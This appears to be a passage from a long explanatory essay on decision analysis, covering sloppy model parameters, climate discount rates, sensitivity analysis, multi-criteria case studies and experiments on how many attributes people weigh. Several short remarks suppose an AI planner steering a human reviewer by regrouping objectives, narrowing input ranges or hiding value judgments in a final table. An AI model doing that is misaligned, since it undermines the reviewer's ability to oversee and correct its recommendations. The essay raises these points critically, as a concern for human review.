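A simple case is a mixture of two radioactive substances. If both decay at a rate of 1 per hour, the total amount left after an hour falls by 9.5% when both rates rise to 1.1. If one rate rises to 1.1 and the other falls to 0.9, the total changes by only 0.5%. The sum of the rates is a "stiff" combination, meaning that it strongly affects the total, while their difference is a "sloppy" one that has little effect. Someone who measures only the total can therefore learn the sum fairly accurately while knowing little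 about either rate. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) extends this example to any number of decay rates.

To test how common this is, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models of systems such as the cell cycle and the body clock, with between about ten and more than two hundred parameters. They measured how much the predicted levels of each molecule changed when the parameters moved slightly from their published values. For small changes, the average squared change in behaviour is approximately

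½(λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + … + λₙzₙ²)

Each z is a weighted sum of the proportional changes in all the parameters, and each λ (an eigenvalue) measures how strongly that combination affects the model's behaviour. In all but one of the models, the largest λ was more than a million times the smallest. Sensitivity scales with the square root of λ, so these models' behaviour is over a thousand times as sensitive to a change in the stiffest combination (largest λ) as to a change in the sloppiest (smallest λ).

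Suppose a model has 30 parameters whose eigenvalues fall evenly over a factor of a million, each about 62% of the one before. If all the parameters varied independently by similar proportions, the top five combinations would produce about 91% of the squared change in behaviour. In that sense a few combinations control the model, but the eigenvalues decline gradually, and Gutenkunst and colleagues found no clear cutoff between important and unimportant combinations.

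They also found that the stiff combinations often included significant amounts of many different parameters. A planner could truthfully tell a reviewer that three quantities determine whether a treatment will work, even if each quantity is a weighted mix of forty chemical reaction rates. The reviewer could not relate such a mix to any familiar idea and would have no simple way to check it. Measuring the individual rates would not be much easier, because one imprecise measurement can ruin the model's predictions.

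The predictions can still be good. In an earlier study of how cells respond to growth factors, researchers fitted 48 parameters to 68 measurements. Every parameter's plausible range spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model made usefully precise predictions about new interventions. Experiments confirmed some of them. A reviewer could reasonably trust such a model because of its record without understanding what drives its predictions.

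Transtrum and colleagues argue that complicated processes often contain a simpler theory that researchers can extract, and that this is why people can understand a complex world. In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) accept that sloppiness helps prediction but warn that it can weaken explanation. If a model fits the data under many parameter values, a good fit is little evidence that the mechanism in the model is the one in the cell. They make this point about the newest whole-cell simulations, which follow individual kinds of molecule through a complete cell cycle and have thousands of uncertain parameters.

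Gelens and colleagues give an example of how a combination of parameters can get a name. A detailed model of cell division in frog embryos has 13 free parameters. A reduced version has only three, because it replaces a group of interacting proteins with a single switch whose response biologists have measured directly. Both versions produce similar cycles. Most people can follow the explanation that a switch turns on when enough of one protein has built up, even though the switch stands for several reactions. But biologists had to discover and measure the switch first, and the reduced model can't explain why the proteins behave like a switch. Gelens and colleagues think researchers have put much more effort into building large simulations than into finding out why they behave as they do, though they don't think such simulations are impossible to understand in principle.

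### The discount rate in estimates of climate damage

Climate policy offers a case in which one input with a name can outweigh almost everything else. Economists who compare the present cost of cutting emissions with the future damage it prevents use a discount rate, which reduces the weight of a cost or benefit for each year of delay. Damage D that occurs in t years has a present value of

D / (1 + r)ᵗ

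where r is the annual discount rate. If climate change will cause $1 trillion of damage in a hundred years, its present value is about $370 billion at a rate of 1%, $52 billion at 3% and $7.6 billion at 5%. The change from 1% to 5% reduces it by a factor of almost fifty. For damage only ten years away, the same change reduces it by about a third.

Suppose a policy costs $100 billion now and would prevent that damage, which scientists think could be from $500 billion to $2 trillion. At a discount rate of 1%, the policy is worth its cost even on the lowest estimate, and at 5% it isn't worth it even on the highest. Better climate science could change the decision only if the rate is between about 1.6% and 3%.

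Studies of full-scale models have found something similar. Wagener and Pianosi describe a re-analysis of the Stern review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. The re-analysis found that the estimated losses varied so much with assumptions about the discount rate and the climate's response to emissions that any conclusion drawn from them would be fragile. In another model, estimates of damage and of the cost of cutting emissions depended mostly on economic inputs such as the discount rate and hardly at all on the climate inputs. Wagener and Pianosi conclude that the model's predictions reveal more about its assumptions than about the differences between policies.

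This is strong support for the idea that a large decision can depend on one understandable thing. But the discount rate is not a fact that nobody knows yet, like next year's rainfall. Economists often break it down using a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the expected growth in consumption per person, δ reduces the weight of future people's welfare simply because they live later, and η sets how much less an extra dollar counts for richer people. Only g is a forecast. Suppose two ministers both expect growth of 1.5% a year. One chooses δ = 0 and η = 1, so the rate is 1.5% and the policy passes at every damage estimate in the range. The other chooses δ = 1.5% and η = 2, so the rate is 4.5% and the policy fails at every estimate.

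No study could show which of the two ministers is right about δ, so the value of information is unsuited to that part of the rate. A planner that averaged over the discount rate as if it were one more uncertain quantity would be making the most important value judgment in the analysis for the reviewer. It would be more useful to show the reviewer the range of rates at which the recommendation changes.

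### Interactions, ranges and missing inputs

A tornado diagram works well for the airport model because the effects of its inputs add up, but it can fail badly when effects interact. Suppose a tunnel has a main pump and a backup pump, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, and it floods only if both fail, at a cost of £100 million. An analyst who starts with both pumps working and switches off one at a time will find no loss either time, so both bars in the diagram will have zero length.

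Variance-based indices detect the problem if the analyst looks beyond the first-order index. Each pump alone accounts for about 9% of the variance in losses, and the interaction between them accounts for the other 82%. Each pump's total index, which includes interactions, is about 91%. A reviewer who saw only the first-order figures might conclude that neither pump matters much.

Saltelli and colleagues illustrate how little one-at-a-time tests cover by treating the possible input values as a cube with the best estimates at its centre. Moving one input at a time never reaches the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. All the tested points lie within a sphere that just touches the cube's faces. With three inputs the sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten it fills only 0.25%. The ranking may still be right, because one-at-a-time tests are adequate for a linear model.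 But of the 280 highly cited papers that Saltelli and colleagues reviewed, only about 7% had a clearly linear model, while 61% had a clearly nonlinear one.

About 34% of those papers used one-at-a-time methods, 41% varied inputs together, and the rest were unclear or had no sensitivity analysis. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), an article in the Autonomous University of Barcelona's research magazine UABDivulga, puts the share of faulty analyses much higher, at 96%. That figure comes from an earlier keyword-search study. Saltelli and colleagues, who read the papers, explain that the search probably missed simpler methods that also vary inputs together.

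Better methods still depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, tried several methods on three models of rivers and crops. The methods mostly ranked the inputs in a similar order, but the choice of ranges was critical. In the airport model, if the analysts overconfidently gave air travel a swing of 4 instead of 10, its share of the variance would fall from 76% to 33%, and soil would rank first with 52%. Saltelli and colleagues note that modellers may be tempted to narrow the ranges when an honest analysis would show that a project could produce either large gains or large losses. A reviewer who receives only the final ranking cannot tell whether a planner has narrowed the ranges.

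Analysts can also test some of the choices they made in building the model. Wagener and Pianosi describe studies that treated such a choice as an extra input, used to switch between alternative versions of the model. In one flood model, the size of the grid squares sometimes mattered more than the uncertainty in the physical parameters. But this works only for alternatives that analysts have thought of. If the ministry's model assumes that the city's existing airport will stay open, none of these methods can show that the best site depends on whether that airport closes.

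## Published multi-criteria analyses of real choices

Decision analysts have also published accounts of how they build a model, which has to happen before any sensitivity analysis. They help people decide what a choice is about and how to compare the options. The decisions in these accounts typically involve about thirteen attributes. Analysts can sometimes drop several without changing the recommendation, and how many they can drop depends partly on which options people have drawn up.

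### From a list of concerns to a choice

An analyst usually begins by asking the people involved what they want, then sorts the answers into a hierarchy of objectives, with broad aims at the top and measurable attributes at the bottom. *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives* (Montibeller, 2018) describes a hierarchy for two United Nations agencies that wanted to know which of seven kinds of dry food deserved the most attention from food-safety regulators. The experts began a two-day meeting with two main criteria, international trade and the burden of disease. During the discussion they added two more, the risks from how people eat each food and from how manufacturers make it, and divided each into three attributes.

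The analyst then scores every option on every attribute. In the food study, dried protein products had the highest burden of disease and scored 100 for it. Cereals scored only 46 but came first overall once the experts weighted and added all the scores.

To set the weights, many analysts ask people to imagine an option that is the worst on every attribute, then choose the attribute they would most like to raise to its best level. That attribute gets 100 points, people rate the other improvements against it, and the analyst divides each rating by the total. The weights should therefore change whenever an attribute's range changes.

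In the airport example, the weights were 0.3 for cost, 0.4 for noise and 0.3 for journey time, and Ridge came first. If the ministry rules out Marsh, only Ridge and Heath remain. The range then shrinks from £3 billion to £1 billion for cost, from 55,000 to 40,000 people for noise, and from 35 to 15 minutes for journey time. If the minister's values stay the same, the weights should become 0.19, 0.56 and 0.25, and Ridge still wins. A minister who kept the old weights would now choose Heath, by 0.6 to 0.4.

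Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, review experiments in which people adjusted the weights they gave to criteria too little when the criteria's ranges changed. They also mention a wind farm study in which one participant gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs.

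The structure of the hierarchy can also change the weights. When people weight all the detailed objectives directly, splitting one objective into two tends to increase its total weight. When they weight the broad aims first and then divide each weight among the parts, each objective in a small group tends to get more weight than each one in a large group. Marttunen and colleagues found this second pattern in 71% of the sets of weights they could test. A planner could therefore influence a reviewer's weights by regrouping the objectives, without misreporting facts.

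The analyst can remove dominated options as soon as the scores are ready. The last steps are to add up the weighted scores and vary the weights, as with the airport sites.

### Cancelling attributes with even swaps

John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed a method called even swaps, which needs no weights. The decision-maker changes an option on one attribute, then changes it on another by just enough to make it as good as the original. Once every option is equal on an attribute, the decision-maker can cross out that attribute. This is a more careful version of Franklin's procedure, because each cancellation involves a specific exchange.

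Suppose a town council is choosing a building for a clinic.

| Building | Rent (£ thousand a year) | Residents within 20 minutes by bus | Months until opening | Parking spaces | Consulting rooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old school | 180 | 30,000 | 12 | 40 | 12 |
| High Street | 260 | 42,000 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Retail park | 210 | 24,000 | 12 | 80 | 14 |

No building dominates another. The council uses rent to make the exchanges:

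1. If High Street opened in 12 months instead of 6, the council would want £20,000 off the rent to compensate. High Street's rent becomes 240, and opening dates no longer matter.
2. The council sets parking at 40 spaces everywhere. It would pay £15,000 for 30 more spaces at High Street, and would want £10,000 off for losing 40 at the retail park. The rents become 255 and 200.
3. It sets consulting rooms at 12. Two more at High Street are worth £20,000 to the council, and two fewer at the retail park would need a £15,000 reduction. The rents become 275 and 185.

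| Building | Adjusted rent (£ thousand a year) | Residents within 20 minutes by bus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old school | 180 | 30,000 |
| High Street | 275 | 42,000 |
| Retail park | 185 | 24,000 |

The old school now dominates the retail park. The council only has to decide whether bringing 12,000 more residents within reach is worth £95,000 a year, or about £8 a year for each additional resident.

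That question is easy to understand, but the council made five other value judgments to reach it, and no one will pay the adjusted rents. If opening six months earlier were worth £60,000 instead of £20,000, the difference in adjusted rent would be £55,000, or less than £5 per resident. A council willing to pay £6 per resident would then choose High Street instead of the old school. If a planner does the swaps and shows a reviewer only the final table, the reviewer approves all five judgments without seeing them.

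### The Denver police ammunition case

In 1974 the Denver police wanted new handgun ammunition because they thought the standard round-nosed bullet too often left a person who had been hit able to shoot back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which flattens on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that such bullets caused far worse injuries. As Dawes tells the story, both sides found ballistics experts to support them and argued for or against particular bullets, without separating what a bullet should do from what each bullet did.

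The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who published the case in 1976, separated the question of what mattered in a bullet from the question of how each bullet performed. The policymakers answered the first by naming three attributes: how well a bullet stopped someone from returning fire, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated 80 bullets on these attributes.

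The ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost the same, because both depended largely on how deeply a bullet penetrated. Stopping effectiveness depended more on the width of the entry wound, so a bullet could be better at stopping people without a matching increase in harm. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The resulting choice was a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them than either the standard bullet or the chief's choice. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

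Dawes presents the case as a success for choosing the right variables and adding them up, but McClelland uses the same data to warn against equal weights. McClelland leaves out harm to bystanders and scores the 80 bullets from 0 to 1 on stopping effectiveness and severity of injury. Severity is the chance that someone shot in the torso would die within two weeks. Eight of the bullets were undominated, but only three could have the highest weighted sum.

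| Bullet | Stopping effectiveness | Low severity of injury | Weights on stopping effectiveness at which it wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least harmful | 0 | 1 | Below 0.33 |
| Compromise | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.33 to 0.54 |
| Most effective | 1 | 0 | Above 0.54 |

With equal weights, the compromise scores 0.57 and the most effective bullet 0.50. For someone whose true weight on stopping effectiveness is 0.7, the compromise is worth 0.45 and the most effective bullet 0.70, so choosing by equal weights loses 35% of the best value.

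Even the meaning of "equal weights" is uncertain here. Dawes says they apply to all three concerns. If the two kinds of harm coincided exactly, counting them separately would give stopping effectiveness a weight of only one third, and on McClelland's figures the compromise would tie with the least harmful bullet. The choice could then depend on whether an analyst listed one kind of harm or two.

Dawes and McClelland can both be right, because the council faced two comparisons. The new bullet was better than the old one on both stopping effectiveness and injury, so people had reason to prefer it however they weighted those concerns. Weights mattered only for choosing among the best of the 80 bullets, and the council's acceptance does not show that equal weights were correct for that choice. Still, the case is good evidence that a bitter public argument can come down to two attributes once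 someone has separated values from facts.

### Cases with longer lists

The Automobile Club of Southern California rated 24 cars on 11 attributes and set a weight for each attribute. The best car scored 68 with the club's weights. McClelland reports from Newman's study that equal weights selected a car that scored 59 on the club's scale, 13% lower. Rank weights, which give 11 points to the most important attribute, 10 to the next and so on down to 1, selected the same car as the club's weights. A buyer would therefore have needed only the order of the weights, but this doesn't show that the buyer could have ignored any of the attributes.

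Large public decisions can involve even longer lists of criteria. Keeney's study of Mexico City's airports used six attributes, but a British committee on radioactive waste used 26 criteria to compare nine options, six for storage and three for deep disposal. Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, describes how outside experts scored the options in 2005 while members of the public and stakeholder groups supplied the weights. To get the weights, the facilitators showed people cards that each described a change from the lowest to the highest score on one criterion, and asked which change mattered more.

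Deep disposal ranked first with every group's weights. It still ranked first when the committee replaced the experts' middle estimates with pessimistic scores for disposal and optimistic scores for the alternative. One member, a former chair of Greenpeace UK, had said he would never accept deep disposal, but he changed his mind "because all the other options are worse". The government adopted the recommendation in 2006 but had still not chosen a site 19 years later.

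A reviewer could understand this result in one sentence saying that the ranking was stable, but that sentence would not name two or three attributes that decided the matter. Phillips doubts that anyone could have handled all the information without a model, except by reducing the problem to two or three objectives, and sees the model as a way to avoid that reduction. The minister would have had to trust the 26 sets of scores or the people who produced them.

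Phillips also describes a British manufacturer whose board had refused for 11 months to change the design of its best-selling product, even though the product had nearly killed a user. Phillips built a decision tree, a diagram of possible choices and later events, with 50 paths. Board members disputed some of its probabilities and financial figures, and Phillips tested their alternatives on a computer at the meeting. The old design came out ahead only if three of the figures changed together, and no member believed all three changes. The board approved the new design that day. Its members could decide by judging those three assumptions instead of following all 50 paths.

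### How many objectives analysts use

Marttunen, Belton and Lienert collected 61 environmental and energy cases, mostly about water management and energy planning. The cases had between 3 and 51 objectives at the lowest level of the hierarchy, with a median of 13.

| Objectives in the analysis | Cases | Weights of 0.05 or less | Weights above 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or fewer | 3 | 4% | 56% |
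| 6 to 10 | 19 | 20% | 11% |
| 11 to 15 | 20 | 46% | 4% |
| More than 15 | 19 | 70% | 2% |

Only three analyses had a list of objectives short enough to resemble the airport table. In the longest lists most objectives had very small weights, but these can add up, so a reviewer could not necessarily ignore many of them. In three cases with 17 to 27 objectives, the five to eight smallest weights together equalled the largest one.

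The largest weight in the longest lists averaged 0.18, which is between the values for the two patterns of weights discussed earlier. If twenty weights fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the largest is 0.28 of the total, and if they fall off as 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, it is 0.13. On the spherical frontier assumed earlier, a person who used only the top five of twenty attributes would get 96% of the best value with the steeper pattern and 80% with the flatter one. The comparison is rough, but the real cases probably lie between those two percentages.

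Individuals' weights may be more concentrated than these figures suggest, because most of the published cases report group averages. Averaging people with different priorities makes the weights look more even. If one person cares only about cost and another only about wildlife, their average weights are equal.

Lists of objectives can also be long for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the decision. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues explain in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies* that specialists want to include all their indicators, that interest groups add objectives that favour the option they already prefer, and that analysts often include an objective to satisfy someone even when they could justify leaving it out.

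### What happens when analysts shorten the list

Keeney and Raiffa suggested testing each objective by asking whether leaving it out could change the best course of action. Marttunen and colleagues think few analysts use the test because the question is too hard to answer in one's head. They worked out the answer for a completed Swiss study of wastewater systems, which had 13 alternatives, 19 objectives and ten stakeholders, each with their own weights.

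Every alternative scored the same on keeping biocides out of the groundwater, so that objective could not affect the choice. For the other objectives, the researchers combined an expert's ratings of importance and range with a test of how the rankings changed when they varied each weight. They then removed six objectives that looked unimportant. This changed the top alternative for only one of the ten stakeholders, whose first and second choices swapped places. For seven of the ten, the top three stayed in the same order.

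This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the six after seeing the scores, and 13 objectives remained. A reviewer also might not have guessed how much the ranking depended on the time that households would spend maintaining their own treatment units, which was at most seven hours per person a year. When the researchers varied the weight on this objective, the best alternative fell to fourth place.

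The Swiss list was easy to shorten partly because many of its objectives were correlated. The same alternatives tended to do well on drainage capacity, pipe failures and infections from direct contact with wastewater, so when the researchers removed one objective, the remaining ones could represent it. Low-cost alternatives, by contrast, tended to have poor drainage. Marttunen and colleagues attribute some of these strong correlations to how the planners created the alternatives, by combining measures into packages that were good or bad in several respects at once.

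The second case in the same paper did not simplify as well. Finnish planners had compared 48 watersheds on 16 objectives to find where new peat extraction would do the most and least harm to water. No two objectives had a correlation above 0.8. An expert rated 11 of the 16 as highly relevant, and the only two that looked dispensable were ones the original team had already dropped. The watersheds differed naturally, whereas people had designed the Swiss packages. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a decision may look simpler when planners have bundled its options.

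### Which decisions reach print

Published cases are not a random sample of decisions. Multi-criteria analysis suits problems that people can structure, and analyses that clients abandon halfway are rarely published. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert also left out papers that reported no weights, gave priority to cases with several stakeholders, and included 14 Finnish and Swiss cases that they already knew.

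Phillips does recount one failure, in which a British company hired consultants to advise on whether to build a new factory. The consultants interviewed its managers, built a model on their own, and presented slides showing the best course of action. The company later told Phillips that the consultants had not adequately addressed the underlying problem. With Phillips's help, the managers then built another model together and chose to refurbish an existing factory. The consultants' approach resembles the proposals for AI systems that submit plans for approval. In this case, the managers could tell that the analysis was inadequate because they knew the business well.

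People also decide which options an analysis will compare. Renn (1986), in *Decision Analytic Tools for Resolving Uncertainty in the Energy Debate*, describes a study for the West German government that combined the concerns of nine organizations, including churches, industry and a conservation society, into nine criteria with up to ten parts each. One decision-maker given the list complained that "too much is too much". Renn warns that analysts who already know the options tend to define the criteria so that the option they intuitively prefer will win, and recommends settling the criteria first, then using them to look for new options.

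The study settled its criteria first, but used four energy scenarios that a parliamentary commission had already drawn up. Two relied heavily on nuclear power, with moderate use of conservation and solar energy, while the other two rejected nuclear power and concentrated on conservation and solar. The commission had designed the scenarios to reflect its members' opposing views, so the choice could reasonably seem to be largely between nuclear power and conservation. A fifth scenario with both nuclear power and strong conservation would have made that tradeoff look much less central.

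## Experiments on how many attributes people attend to

The environmental cases that Marttunen, Belton and Lienert collected had a median of 13 objectives, yet people who have made a hard decision often say it came down to two or three things. Perhaps only two or three objectives made a difference, or perhaps people can keep only a few considerations in mind, so every decision seems to them to depend on a few. A minister who chose Ridge for its cost and noise would give the same account in both cases. If the minister could keep only a few considerations in mind, a short summary could feel complete even when it left out something that should have changed the decision.

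### Working out which cues a person used

Psychologists often study this with policy capturing. They show a person many cases described by the same cues, record the person's judgment of each case, and fit a regression to the judgments:

J = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

Here J is the judgment, each x is a cue, each b is the estimated weight of that cue, and e is the part of J that the equation doesn't explain. The models of judges in Dawes's table are equations of this kind. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) reviews studies that fitted such equations to the judgments of loan officers, literary critics, trout hatchery employees and US senators. The equations accounted for most of the predictable variation in those judgments.

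Policy capturing seemed to show that experts use less information than they think. The Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter written for CIA analysts, describes a study in which stock market analysts predicted the price growth of 50 securities and then explained how they had weighted the facts about each. The chapter cites at least eight studies of this type. Regression equations fitted to the experts' judgments always described those judgments better than the experts' own explanations did, and the experts overestimated how many factors affected them. The psychologist Roger Shepard suggested that we remember having attended to each factor at some time, but don't notice that we seldom consider more than one or two at once.

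However, the number of cues people appear to use in such studies depends heavily on how researchers count them. Many researchers count a cue as used only if its weight is statistically significant. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, objects that a weight can fail this test because the study was too small. In one study, 26 psychiatrists decided whether to prescribe a drug based on eight symptoms. By this test, they used an average of 2.4 symptoms at a significance threshold of 0.05, but 1.0 at a threshold of 0.001.

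The standard error of a weight, which measures how uncertain the estimate is, shows what else affects the count:

standard error of b = (sⱼ / sₓ) × √[(1 − R²) / ((1 − Rₓ²)(m − k − 1))]

Here sⱼ and sₓ are the standard deviations of the judgments and the cue, m is the number of cases, k is the number of cues, and R² is the share of the variance in the judgments that the equation explains. Rₓ² is the share of the cue's variance that the other cues predict. If Rₓ² is 90%, the standard error is about 3.2 times what it would be with independent cues, so a cue that a person uses can easily look unimportant.

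In an example from Beckstead with 30 cases and six cues, one cue had a standardized weight of about 0.3 but was not statistically significant. If its true weight equaled the estimate, a study of that size would fail to detect it 58% of the time.

A weight can also be small because the cue rarely matters in the cases shown. Suppose the minister would reject any airport site with a burial ground, whatever its other merits, but only one of the 100 imaginary sites the minister judges has one. The regression may then give that cue almost no weight.

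A good fit also doesn't prove that people add up cues, because a plain sum can closely match a formula that isn't a sum, as in the ellipse experiment. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) studied how two stockbrokers rated stocks on 11 factors and found that, for both, the effect of one factor often depended on the level of another.

### Horse-race handicappers

Paul Slovic also tested what happens when experts receive more information, and described the experiment in a 1973 talk to financial researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. Eight experienced handicappers, who predict horse races from past results, looked at a list of 88 facts about each horse, such as the weight it would carry and the jockey's record. Each chose the five he would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40. They then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 real races, with names and dates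 removed, with each of the four amounts of information.

On average, the handicappers were as accurate with five facts as with 40. As they received more facts, three became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same. All of them became more confident. According to the Center for the Study of Intelligence, their confidence matched their accuracy when they had five facts, but they were overconfident with more.

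The changes for individual handicappers may be mostly chance. If a handicapper picks the winner in a fifth of races, the standard error over 40 races is about six percentage points. The average over all eight handicappers is more reliable, but a small benefit from the extra facts could still go undetected.

The result fits two explanations. The other 35 facts may have contained little that the best five didn't, in which case predicting a race is fairly simple. Or they may have contained useful information that the handicappers couldn't combine. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), which reproduces passages of the talk on a website about trading, contains some evidence for the second explanation. When the handicappers judged the same race twice, their rankings often changed, and they changed more when the handicappers had more information. This extra inconsistency could have cancelled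 a gain from the extra facts. Fitting a regression to all 40 facts and testing it on new races would help to distinguish between the explanations.

Stuart Oskamp found a similar pattern when 32 psychologists read a case file in four parts and answered 25 questions about the person's character after each part. Their confidence rose strongly as they read, but their accuracy hardly improved. A reviewer who asks an AI system for more detail might likewise become more certain of a plan without judging it better.

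### Livestock judges who used ten cues or one

If people can use only two or three cues, that limit should apply to livestock judges too. Beckstead describes two 1978 experiments in which Ruth Phelps and James Shanteau asked seven judges to rate the breeding quality of young female pigs. In one, the judges rated 128 pigs described by 11 cues that varied independently. In the other, they rated photographs of eight pigs and scored each photograph on the same 11 cues. They did this twice, for 16 ratings per judge.

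| | Descriptions | Photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings per judge | 128 | 16 |
| Average number of significant cues, out of 11 | 10.1 | 0.9 |
| Fewest and most significant cues for any judge | 9 and 11 | 0 and 3 |

Phelps and Shanteau attributed the difference to correlations between the characteristics of real pigs. Beckstead thinks sample size was a large part of it. With a single cue, a correlation has to reach about 0.50 to be significant in 16 ratings, but only 0.17 in 128. Beckstead also calculated how strongly each cue was related to each judge's ratings. In 35 of the 77 combinations of judge and cue, the relationship was stronger with photographs, although almost none of the cues counted as used there. (This comparison is somewhat generous to the photographs, since small samples exaggerate such estimates.)

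The experiment with descriptions is good evidence that experts can use ten cues in a familiar task, but it doesn't show that they weighed ten at once. If a judge had noticed two unusual features of each pig, and these varied from pig to pig, all 11 cues could still have become significant over 128 ratings. Shepard's explanation could therefore be right about each judgment, and the experts could also be right that they used many cues overall.

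### Decisions in bail and traffic courts

Judges in court have less time than people in most experiments, and their decisions have real consequences. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, compared two models of bail decisions in two courts. The more complex model represented what due process requires. The simpler one, the matching heuristic, checks a few cues in order, predicts a strict decision as soon as one cue supports it, and predicts a lenient decision if none does.

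The simple model predicted the decisions better in both courts. Its cues were earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, so Dhami concluded that the judges were "passing the buck".

Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, report Arndt Bröder's criticism that Dhami's comparisons gave the matching heuristic an extra adjustable parameter. They compared the models on 639 cases from two Israeli traffic judges, using 11 variables that included the seriousness of the offence, previous offences and whether the driver came to court. They let each type of model use its best number of variables and tested it on cases not used to fit it. The matching heuristic did not beat the weighted models, but it came close while using only some of the variables.

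The earlier tests of few-cue rules would lead us to expect this near-tie. When a few cues and a weighted sum usually give the same answer, we can't tell from a person's answers which method that person used. The judges may have considered two facts or ten. To find out, a researcher would need cases where the two methods disagree, or a record of what the judges looked at.

Leiser and Schatzberg also cite a review by Bröder and Ben Newell, who think that weighing many cues may be easier than psychologists had assumed and that the main effort is finding the information. If so, a reviewer with a clear table of ten attributes might use more of them than one who has to search a long report for them.

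### Objectives people leave out

In all of these studies, researchers supplied the attributes, but a person making a real choice has to think of them first. In a 2008 study, Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, then showed them a fuller list and asked which of its items were also relevant. People had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognized as relevant, and they rated the missing ones about as important as the ones they had listed.

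The people thought the missing attributes mattered, so this result can't be explained by the decision having only a few relevant ones. It might still overstate the problem, since an objective on a printed list can sound worth having even if a person would never give up anything for it.

*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) lists the omission of important variables among the biases that are hard to correct. It recommends prompting people for more objectives and alternatives, asking about extreme scenarios, and working in groups. An AI planner could easily do the prompting. But if it only summarized the objectives the minister had listed, the burial ground might go unmentioned.

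### Attributes ignored in choice surveys

Economists often use surveys to estimate what people would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner river. Each respondent chooses several times between options that differ in price and other attributes. The economist estimates the weights on the attributes that best explain the choices, then divides the weight on a cleaner river by the weight on each pound of cost to estimate how many pounds people would pay for it. Some respondents ignore one or more attributes, which economists call attribute non-attendance.

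Suppose everyone gives a cleaner river a weight of 0.6. Two thirds of the respondents give each pound a weight of 0.03, so they would pay 0.6/0.03, or £20. The others ignore the price, so they give each pound a weight of zero. The average weight on a pound is then 0.02, and an economist who divided the averages would get £30, which is 50% more than anyone who considered the price would pay.

The people who ignored the price may still care about money. If every option costs between £1 and £3, the price may not be worth their attention, but they would probably notice it if the range were £100 to £300. Others may have ignored it because the survey was tiring or because they wouldn't actually have to pay. A researcher who sees only the choices can't easily tell these reasons apart.

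People also ignore attributes at some stages of a choice and not at others. In a 2004 study of cameras with seven attributes, Timothy Gilbride and Greg Allenby estimated that 58% of people screened the cameras on one attribute, 33% on two and 2% on three. After screening out unacceptable options, a person can still weigh every attribute of the rest. Slovic and colleagues describe the same sequence in studies that asked people to think aloud. When there were many options, people tended to compare them on one attribute and reject some, then weigh the advantages and disadvantages of the rest. Someone who says a choice "came down to price and weight" may therefore be describing only the first or last stage.

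### The priority heuristic and its critics

Some psychologists think people avoid tradeoffs even in choices with very few attributes. In 2006, Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic as a model of how people choose between two gambles. For gambles that can only win money, it has three steps:

1. Compare the smallest amounts each gamble can pay. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest possible prize, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
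2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting those minimum amounts. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the larger maximum prize.

Suppose one gamble has a 50% chance of paying £100 and another has a 39% chance of paying £240, and both otherwise pay nothing. The minimum is zero for both. The chances of getting nothing are 50% and 61%, a difference of 11 points, so the heuristic picks the £100 gamble at the second step, without comparing the prizes. The average payoffs are £50 and £93.60. If the chance of winning £240 rises to 41%, the difference falls to nine points and the heuristic picks the £240 gamble.

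Across 260 published pairs of gambles, the heuristic predicted the majority's choice 87% of the time. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading model in which people make tradeoffs, predicted it 77% of the time. But on a further 450 pairs, the heuristic did better than such models only when the average payoff of one gamble was no more than twice that of the other. When the ratio was larger, the tradeoff models beat the heuristic, but they did no better than simply predicting that people would choose the gamble with the higher average payoff.

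Supporters of the heuristic reply that people use it only for difficult choices and see the answer to easy ones directly. But judging whether one gamble is worth more than twice the other seems to require combining prizes and chances in some way, which is the tradeoff the heuristic was supposed to avoid.

Michael Birnbaum argued in 2008 that the rival theories do at least as well as the heuristic when researchers estimate the theories' parameters from the data, and that the heuristic fails on published choices that the contest left out. Eric Johnson and colleagues recorded which numbers people looked at before choosing. People often looked back and forth between a prize and its probability, as they would if they were combining the two, instead of comparing the gambles one attribute at a time.

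Even if the heuristic perfectly described how people choose, that would not be evidence about what the choice requires. In the example, someone who follows the heuristic gives up nearly half of the average payoff.

### Separating limited attention from a simple decision

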